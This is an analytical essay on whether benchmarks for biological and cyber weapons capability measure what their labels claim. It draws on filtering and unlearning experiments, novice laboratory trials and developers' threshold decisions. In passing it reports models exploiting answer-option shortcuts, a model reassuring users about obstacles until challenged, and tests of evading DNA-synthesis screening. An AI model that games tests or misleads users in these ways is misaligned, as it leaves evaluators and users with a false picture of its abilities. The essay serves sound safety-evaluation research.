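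O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they used a strong filter that removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A weak filter removed the same documents in the main stage but fewer in the final stage.

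| Training text | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 53% | 73% | 43% |
| Weak filter | 41% | 57% | 34% |
| Strong filter | 40% | 49% | 35% |

The filters lowered accuracy on WMDP but left general ability almost unchanged. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the strong filter and to 44.8% with the weak one. So at least some WMDP items require something that models learn from biology text.

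Removing biology text lowered accuracy by 17 to 24 points on the shortcut questions, compared with 8 or 9 on the robust questions. This is surprising because the removal should have made little difference to the shortcut questions if models could answer them without biology. Accuracy on the shortcut questions had further to fall, but the strong filter still removed about half of the accuracy above chance in both groups. The weak filter removed about a third of it on the shortcut questions and half on the robust ones.

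One explanation is that guessing from the options often takes knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows virology may see that only one of four statements is true without reading the question. The row for such an item should still have a 1 for biology, even though the item is badly written. Another is that models need to have read a lot of biology to notice which option sounds most like a textbook. O'Brien and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other. Either way, discarding every item that a model can answer from the options alone may remove some that measure knowledge.

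The filtered models still scored well above chance on the robust questions. When they were not shown the answer options, they scored between 24% and 27%, roughly chance, while the unfiltered model scored 36%. Their above-chance accuracy on the robust questions therefore probably came mostly from comparing the options.

The researchers also checked whether the filters had only made the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples, after removing documents that contained the listed biology terms. Both models gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

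In another test, the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer to each of 1,000 new questions. The filtered models then did well, so they evidently lacked the stored facts but could still use them when given the text. This weakens the claim that a model with a low WMDP score probably can't help an attacker, because a model with a search tool could look up some of the facts.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to suppress biology knowledge further by training filtered models on documents full of false biology, but scores often went up. They suspect that the documents made the models more attuned to biological concepts, which helped the models exploit patterns in the multiple-choice questions. If so, a model's WMDP score can partly improve without the model learning any true biology.

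### How far these experiments test individual items

The experiment can only test items that the unfiltered model could answer. If that model scored 43% on the robust items by knowing some answers and guessing the rest at random, it knew about 24% of the answers. Filtering can't remove knowledge the model never had, so the rows for the other 76% remain untested. A stronger model would be more informative but would cost more, and this project's computing contract was already worth $476,000.

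The filters also removed knowledge unrelated to weapons. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents that the term list flagged were on the target topics. The list included terms as general as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". The results therefore support the label "biology" for WMDP's items better than the label "hazardous biology". WMDP divides its biology questions into six topics, so a more precise experiment would filter out one topic at a time and check whether only that topic's questions became harder.

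Li and colleagues had earlier tried unlearning, a less compute-intensive intervention that modifies a finished model to remove particular knowledge. One model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its accuracy on MMLU's introductory virology and computer security questions dropped sharply, so unlearning had removed knowledge of more than weapons of mass destruction, the subject in WMDP's name.

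The fall to 29.3% is also suspiciously large. If unlearning had removed only knowledge, the model should still have been able to use shortcuts such as picking the longest answer, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models apparently did. Li and colleagues report that their other unlearned model produced gibberish when they attacked it with adversarial prompts. Unlearning may have disrupted the models' handling of any text on the subject, which would make every item that mentions it harder, whatever skill the item required.

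O'Brien and colleagues found a similar problem with circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly restored the lost answers, so circuit breaking had not removed the knowledge. The same training did not restore the filtered models' knowledge, which makes filtering the training data the better test of what an item requires.

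### Search, general reasoning and answer keys

The novice study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues also works as an audit of whether people can solve items by searching and reasoning. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology worked on the question-and-answer benchmarks, with up to an hour and a half for each VCT or HPCT item. Without AI, they scored 10.4% on the HPCT and lower on the VCT. Most of these items are therefore too hard for an intelligent layperson with a search engine. AI models could still solve them through shortcuts, since they may have been trained on the relevant papers.

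Public items have another weakness, because participants can find them online. Some found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, posted in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They continued with LAB-Bench because participants had found few of its questions, and they asked participants not to look at the answers.

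Benchmark developers did most of the known checking of answer keys before publication. Two experts checked each WMDP question, reviewers compared LABBench2 answers with their sources, and the Cybench team wrote a script for every task to prove it could be solved. These checks should catch many mistakes, but they don't give an error rate for the finished benchmarks.

Audits of general benchmarks for AI agents show why an outside check would be worthwhile. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Cybench is less vulnerable to this fault because an agent has to produce a secret string, although it could still obtain the string in a way the task's designers did not intend.

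### Trials with human novices

Benchmarks of biological knowledge matter mainly because a model that does well on them might help someone do dangerous work in a laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to get practical results. Researchers call the gain from using AI "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access.

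*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

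The first four rows of the table show average scores on the computer-based tasks in the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues. The last two rows show the share of people who succeeded in this trial. Both studies took place around mid-2025 and gave people many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

| Task | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% |
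| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Coding task about DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task, with a key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI help raised novices' VCT scores more than fivefold, past the experts' 22.2%. In the laboratory, four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the laboratory tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

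The laboratory trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, much higher than the rates they observed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a benefit that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The results are good evidence against a fivefold gain like the one on the VCT, but weak evidence against a modest one.

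The two studies differ in their participants as well as their tasks. Most people in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, half of them in biological sciences, whereas the VCT group had no such background. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer-based tasks and laboratory work.

Earlier trials also show no simple split between written and practical tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a written trial that OpenAI ran with 100 people in 2024, which found at most a mild benefit. A later trial by Anthropic found that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Laboratory trials with eight and ten people were too small to be conclusive. Both the models and the tasks differed between these trials.

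### Why benchmark gains did not carry over to the laboratory

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks leave out skills that novices need. Experts write the questions in technical language, so the benchmarks don't test whether a model can help a user who can't describe the problem. A novice has to decide what to ask, recognise bad advice and then do the work by hand. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because they needed to see techniques demonstrated. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

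Manual skill can't be the whole explanation, though, because more than half of the group without AI grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that laboratory inexperience is a weak protection against misuse in any case, since the simplest routes require only basic skills.

Some of the failures came from the models. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed this in the DNA assembly task, where models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI ordered materials sooner than those without it but were about as likely to order the right ones.

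This raises doubts about the benchmarks, because the researchers had chosen the models partly for their scores on the VCT and on questions about DNA assembly. Laurent and colleagues report that models had surpassed the human baseline on LAB-Bench's DNA assembly questions, although they note doubts about how well the baseline represents human ability. Those questions are multiple-choice and cover one narrow part of each procedure. Choosing the best of several designs is evidently easier than producing a complete one, so questions labelled "plans DNA assembly" would leave out much of what the real task requires. LABBench2 now requires a complete design and tests it in a computer simulation, but it has only 14 such tasks.

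Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, so a new trial might show more uplift. To learn which missing skill matters most, researchers could add a group of novices who receive written advice from a human expert. If that group also struggled, poor model advice could not be the main obstacle.

AI brought no gain in one computer-based task, the long virology design task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues think this is because they had given all participants the key scientific paper, which left less for the AI to find. That would match O'Brien and colleagues' finding that models without stored knowledge do well once they have the right passage. But no group worked without the paper, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is only a hint about what the AI contributed.

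Evidence on human uplift in cybersecurity is thinner. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares people who used AI in a live 24-hour competition with AI agents working alone on the same challenges. This comparison measures what people add to AI, so it doesn't measure uplift. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) follows a single student with no hacking experience. Neither study can show whether a higher Cybench score means more help for a novice attacker.

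### Obstacles to checking a complete skill map

The papers on WMDP, LABBench2 and Cybench sort their items by topic or type of task. Neither these papers nor *Deep Ignorance* nor the human trials give a Q-matrix for a whole benchmark or validate one against response data. A developer or government institute may have done so privately.

Secrecy is one obstacle to item audits, because an outside analyst has to read the items to identify the skills they measure. The VCT and HPCT answers were not public at the time of the novice study. There are good reasons for secrecy, since public items leak into training data and search results, and some could help an attacker. The most sensitive items are the hardest to check because they were removed from WMDP altogether. Some dangerous capabilities may have no items to audit. Caban cites an analysis of almost 195,000 benchmark questions that found none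 on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

Another obstacle is the small number of models tested. The original Cybench study tested eight models on 40 tasks, which gives 320 answers. A DINA model for those tasks would have 80 slip and guess rates to estimate, in addition to the map and the models' skills. By comparison, the MATH study had 2,765 models. Developers could test many more models on dangerous-capability benchmarks, including unfinished versions from different stages of training, but many of these would be closely related.

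Refusals also distort the data. When Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested models alone on the long virology task, they scored refusals as zero. Under that rule, a model that could pass 80% of a benchmark's items but refused half of all items at random would score 40%. The damage to a skill map may be worse if refusals are not random. Models trained to be cautious would fail the most alarming items together, and a procedure that estimates the map could add a column for this pattern. An analyst might then name the column "advanced virology" when it actually measures safety training.

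Evaluators can reduce this problem by recording refusals separately or testing versions without safeguards. Hong and colleagues turned off the models' safety classifiers for their trial. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) points out that existing biology benchmarks do not identify which part of a deployed system changed an answer. It tested six configurations of a biology assistant, and two met its criteria. In both, the effect came from the model provider's own behaviour, and safeguards added afterwards had no further effect.

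Recovering a map under DINA requires items that isolate each skill, but many of the most realistic tasks combine several. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring five abilities separately: acquiring information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, carrying out physical work and recovering from failure. The written benchmarks cover mainly the first three. Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia have a $3.4 million grant to study how benchmark scores relate to real laboratory capability, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

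## What a wrong skill map does to capability threshold decisions

Developers write capability thresholds as descriptions of what people could do with a model. Someone then has to judge whether test results fit the description, and the answer depends on what the tests measure.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist.

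OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a Critical model. According to the wording quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High model in biology and chemistry gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what 2021 tools offered.

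### How scores enter the decision

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people weigh the evidence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Every three to six months, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report that sets out evaluation results and any other evidence the company considered.

Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance. It stopped in October 2024, arguing that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious for the threshold in question. The policy in force since July 2026 still doesn't specify any tests that would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. This lets the company drop a test if its skill map turns out to be wrong, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to know which results would have changed its decision.

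The policy does not require evidence that an evaluation's items measure the skill the evaluation is named for. Its closest provision is external review, in which reviewers who must know how evaluations can mislead comment on the strength of the Risk Report's reasoning. Anthropic has to commission a review only if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests one. Reviewers receive the report with few or no redactions, but the policy does not require Anthropic to give them the test items or the model's answers.

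Both companies have separate documents that link their practices to legal requirements, including the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

How much validity evidence a developer needs depends on what it wants to conclude. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that preliminary results were too strong to rule this level out. That conclusion requires only that the tests might measure the dangerous skill. To rule the level out, a developer needs to know that a model with the skill would have scored higher than the tested model.

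### Three system cards from 2026

When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how scores led to a decision. The table lists the card's automated tests for CB-1 and the score at which Anthropic considers each result notable.

| Test | Result | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.81 | above 0.80 |
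| Long virology task 2 | 0.87 | above 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Evading DNA synthesis screening | 1 of 10 pathogens | all 10 |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed the CB-1 threshold. The company had already treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities, and Mythos 5.1 was generally more capable, so Anthropic kept the corresponding safeguards. The scores supported that decision, but the company would probably have made it without them.

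Anthropic gave little weight to the DNA screening result, which pointed the other way. It doubts the score shows whether a design would work biologically, because the automatic grading may reject valid approaches and accept some that would fail. It plans to drop the test. In the same system card, Anthropic set aside a high score for similar reasons. A version of the model without safeguards scored within the range for a threshold on harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

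Both doubts are reasonable. Anthropic had already raised the one about the screening test in earlier system cards, so it did not invent that doubt to explain away this model's result. Publishing doubts in advance helps outside readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a developer would have raised the same doubt if the score had been different.

Anthropic did control for one unwanted requirement, the model's willingness to answer. For several of the tests, it used an earlier "helpful-only" version trained without the usual safeguards. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic believes this did not affect its conclusions.

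The CB-2 decision relied more on human judgment. Biology experts who worked with the model gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and no expert in either field gave it a 4.

In a separate exercise, two teams with plant disease specialists and three with general microbiologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop pathogen. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. Five teams were too few to measure the remaining gap precisely.

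Anthropic nevertheless ruled out CB-2, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that only experts would catch. This amounts to one row of an unwritten skill map, in which a model with any of these weaknesses cannot replace a rare specialist. The row is plausible, but a team using the model might make up for some of the weaknesses itself. Anthropic's own example of a well-resourced team includes people with recent PhDs from leading programmes, who might catch many of the model's mistakes. If so, the threshold would require less of the model than the row does.

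Anthropic kept the expanded biology safeguards it had chosen for the previous model, Mythos 5, so a mistake about CB-2 would have mattered less than the formal decision suggests. Its *System Card* for Mythos 5 (June 2026) had also ruled out CB-2 but called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Anthropic ruled out CB-2 again in November for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody knew what higher number would have changed it. In the model's team exercise, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Teams also reported serious problems with the software around the model, which the model did not necessarily cause. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect the need to work around these problems, which a better-equipped attacker would not face.

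### A false rule-out from five items

The size of these errors is easier to see in a small example. Suppose a developer tests for a dangerous skill, A, with five items that have a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. Before the test, the developer gives even odds that the model has A. If the items require only A, each pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each failure divides them by 0.8/0.1, or 8:

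odds after the test = odds before × 4.5^(passes) ÷ 8^(failures)

Now suppose the items also require skill B, and the model has A but not B. It passes each item 20% of the time, so it typically passes one of the five. The developer, who trusts the label, calculates odds of 4.5/8⁴, or a 0.1% chance that the model has A, and falsely rules A out. This error is likely because such a model passes two items or fewer 94% of the time, and even two passes would put the calculated chance at only 4%.

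Under the correct map, failing four items shows only that the model probably lacks A, B or both. If all four combinations of the skills were equally likely before the test, the failures lower the chance that the model has A from 50% to 33%.

The mistake is dangerous only if an attacker can do without B or get it elsewhere. The VCT could lead to this mistake because only 107 of its 279 items can be answered without images. A model that cannot read images but passes half of those 107 items would score about 19% on the whole test if it failed all the rest. That is below the experts' 22.1%, the mark for a notable result, even though the model may know far more virology than its score implies. A user could make up for the missing skill by describing the photograph in words.

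### A false alarm from five items

A shortcut causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a pattern in the answer options lets models without A pass each of the five items 80% of the time, while models with A still pass 90%. A model without A will typically pass four of the five. The developer calculates odds of 4.5⁴/8, or about 51 to 1, and puts the chance that the model has A at 98%. An analyst who knew about the shortcut would put it at 44%, because a model without A is slightly more likely than one with A to pass exactly four items.

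The table gives the chance that the model has A for every possible result under the three maps.

| Items passed | Items require A only (the label) | Items require A and B | Items require A, but a shortcut exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.003% | 33% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 33% | 7% |
| 2 | 4% | 34% | 14% |
| 3 | 59% | 55% | 26% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% | 44% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 64% |

If the items require both skills, the chance that the model has A never falls below a third, however badly it does, so the test cannot rule A out. If the shortcut exists, even a perfect score leaves that chance at 64%. The same five items can therefore be good for detecting a skill but useless for ruling it out, or the reverse, depending on how the items can be solved.

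### Why a longer test makes both errors worse

With ten items instead of five, a model that has A but not B typically passes two. The developer now puts the chance that the model has A at about one in 830,000. Under the correct map, the chance is still 33%, because items that need both skills can't distinguish a model with only A from a model with neither. In the shortcut example, eight passes out of ten raise the developer's estimate from 98% to 99.96%, while the correct estimate falls from 44% to 39%.

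Adding items with different requirements can solve the problem, but only if the analyst also reconsiders the map. Suppose the model with A but not B passes one of the original five items, then passes two new items that really require only A. Under the correct map, the chance that it has A rises to 91%. An analyst who still trusts the original label would get only 2%, because the four earlier failures outweigh the two new passes.

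The developer could also test the model for B directly. If the model has B, the first two columns of the table give practically the same answer, so the developer no longer has to decide which of those two maps is right. For image reading, this test would take little effort.

### What each error costs

A developer should add safeguards when the expected cost of leaving them out is higher than the expected cost of adding them. If safeguards would prevent the harm, that means adding them when:

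chance that the model has the capability > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a false rule-out)

If a false rule-out is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1%. A developer could reasonably choose a cutoff this low for biological weapons, but the developer in the first example, whose estimate was 0.1%, still wouldn't add safeguards. To add them at that estimate, the developer would have to consider a false rule-out more than 900 times as bad as a false alarm. Choosing a low cutoff doesn't compensate for a wrong skill map if the map makes the estimated probability far too small.

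False alarms burden ordinary users, and developers can observe the effects. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, launched in June with safeguards that send some queries to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and reported that they took effect in under 5% of sessions on average. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that by August the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites biomedical organisations to apply for the less restricted version.

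Safeguards can stop harmless requests even when the model is dangerous, so these blocks were not necessarily false alarms about the model. But the case shows that users notice blocked requests and complain, and the developer can then loosen the safeguards within weeks. A false rule-out may produce no complaints until someone misuses the model, and by then the harm may be irreversible. Developers will therefore probably learn more from false alarms than from false rule-outs, which could push them to loosen safeguards too far.

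### Deciding without knowing the right map

A developer that is unsure which map is right can list the plausible ones, calculate the chance of the dangerous skill under each, and see whether the decision changes. With a 1% cutoff and four passes, all three maps in the table lead to additional safeguards, so the developer does not need to know which is right to make this decision. With one pass, the labelled map no longer leads to additional safeguards, but the other two do. The developer then has a reason to write new items, test for B, or add the safeguards until it knows more.

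If the developer can say how plausible each map is, it can combine them:

chance of A = the sum, over all maps, of (chance that the map is right, given the answers) × (chance of A under that map)

Suppose the developer is initially 90% sure that the label is right and gives a 10% chance that the items also require B. One pass out of five is somewhat more likely if the items also require B, so the chance that they do rises to 14%. The combined chance that the model has A is then 4.9%, over 40 times the figure under the label alone. The initial 10% doubt about the map therefore moves the result from well below the cutoff to well above it.

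The same doubt matters much less after a high score. If the developer thinks the shortcut map has a 10% chance of being right and the model passes four items, the chance of A drops from 98% to 88%, and the decision stays the same. So when wrongly ruling out a capability is the worse error, developers gain the most from checking the maps of tests that models fail.

The weights for the maps are hard to justify. The tested model's five answers give little evidence about which map is right, so the weights have to come from other models' answers, expert judgement or experiments such as filtering the training data. These sources can all be wrong in the same direction, and the list of maps can omit the true one. A developer that cannot defend any particular weights can still report the result under each map and explain which one it relied on.

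This would be a change from common practice, which often leaves out even simpler kinds of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Another option is to act as though the model had crossed the threshold without deciding whether it has. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, which its policy required only for models above the threshold. This approach works well when the extra precaution imposes little burden, but it is harder to justify when the precaution would block a lot of legitimate research.

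### The case for doing without skill maps

Developers could reply that they never base a threshold decision on a benchmark alone. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also used expert ratings, team exercises and attempts by its own science fellows to design a dangerous agent. These methods don't depend on item labels, and they can reveal weaknesses that a test score would miss. For example, the model tended to reassure users about obstacles until they challenged it.

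This is a good reason not to panic over an error in one benchmark. But it assumes that the scores are insufficient, and it leaves open how much weight each piece of evidence gets. In the first example, suppose a panel of experts produces evidence that is ten times as likely if the model has A than if it lacks A. If an analyst takes the mislabelled test at face value, the panel's evidence raises the estimated chance of A from 0.1% to only 1.1%. The panel can correct the error only if someone discounts the test.

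Exercises with people also require skill, partly from the user. Anthropic's fellows found that they needed subject knowledge to ask questions that drew out useful information. A low result might therefore mean that the model lacks knowledge or that the participants couldn't draw it out. CB-1 concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, so expert ratings measure something somewhat different.

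A second argument is that a general capability score may predict danger well enough. Anthropic's CB-1 decision partly worked this way, carrying forward the decision about earlier models to a more capable one. This approach takes little effort, and evidence from ordinary benchmarks gives it some support. In Liu and colleagues' MATH study, a model's average mastery of 28 skills added almost no information beyond its plain accuracy.

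General capability is a poor guide to models with unusual skill profiles. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one on a broad knowledge test but knew much less biology. A developer could just as easily make a model that is mediocre overall and strong in virology. Comparing new models with earlier ones also requires somebody to have decided about the first model on other grounds. To show that a general score predicts danger, researchers would have to compare it with real outcomes. The largest laboratory trial of novices found no clear benefit from models that had done very well on the VCT.

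Developers can also define a threshold by its effects. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is for AI capabilities to start progressing at twice the usual rate, plausibly because of automation. Checking this doesn't require a skill map, but people can still disagree about what counts as progress. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and objects to the company's conclusion that it had not reached the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, only a doubling in the overall pace of progress counts, so a large contribution from AI does not qualify if other factors are slowing progress down. Developers can't wait for the effect in the case of biological weapons, because the threshold is meant to help prevent it.

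The last argument is that models now do so well on many benchmarks that there is little left to diagnose. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish them well. If a model passes every item, it evidently has whatever skills the items need, so it doesn't matter whether the map left one out. The bottom row of the five-item table is an example, with 99.9% under both of the first two maps.

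But the same row shows that a perfect score does not prove that a model avoided shortcuts. As scores approach the maximum, false rule-outs become less of a concern and false alarms become harder to detect. Anthropic, for example, could not tell whether the score on its manipulation test reflected a real ability to influence people.

Models also score well below the maximum on many of the tests that matter for thresholds. Three recent Claude models scored 0.55, 0.58 and 0.59 on the VCT, and the models that scored 0.55 and 0.59 swapped places when tested with the older version of the test software. Ulurmak and Kurban note that scores can bunch together like this below the maximum. Each of the three models fails more than 40% of the items, possibly because of faulty answer keys, difficulty with images or missing virological knowledge, but the averages do not show which. An analyst with the item-by-item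 answers could at least check whether all three fail the same items, and then read those items to see what they require.
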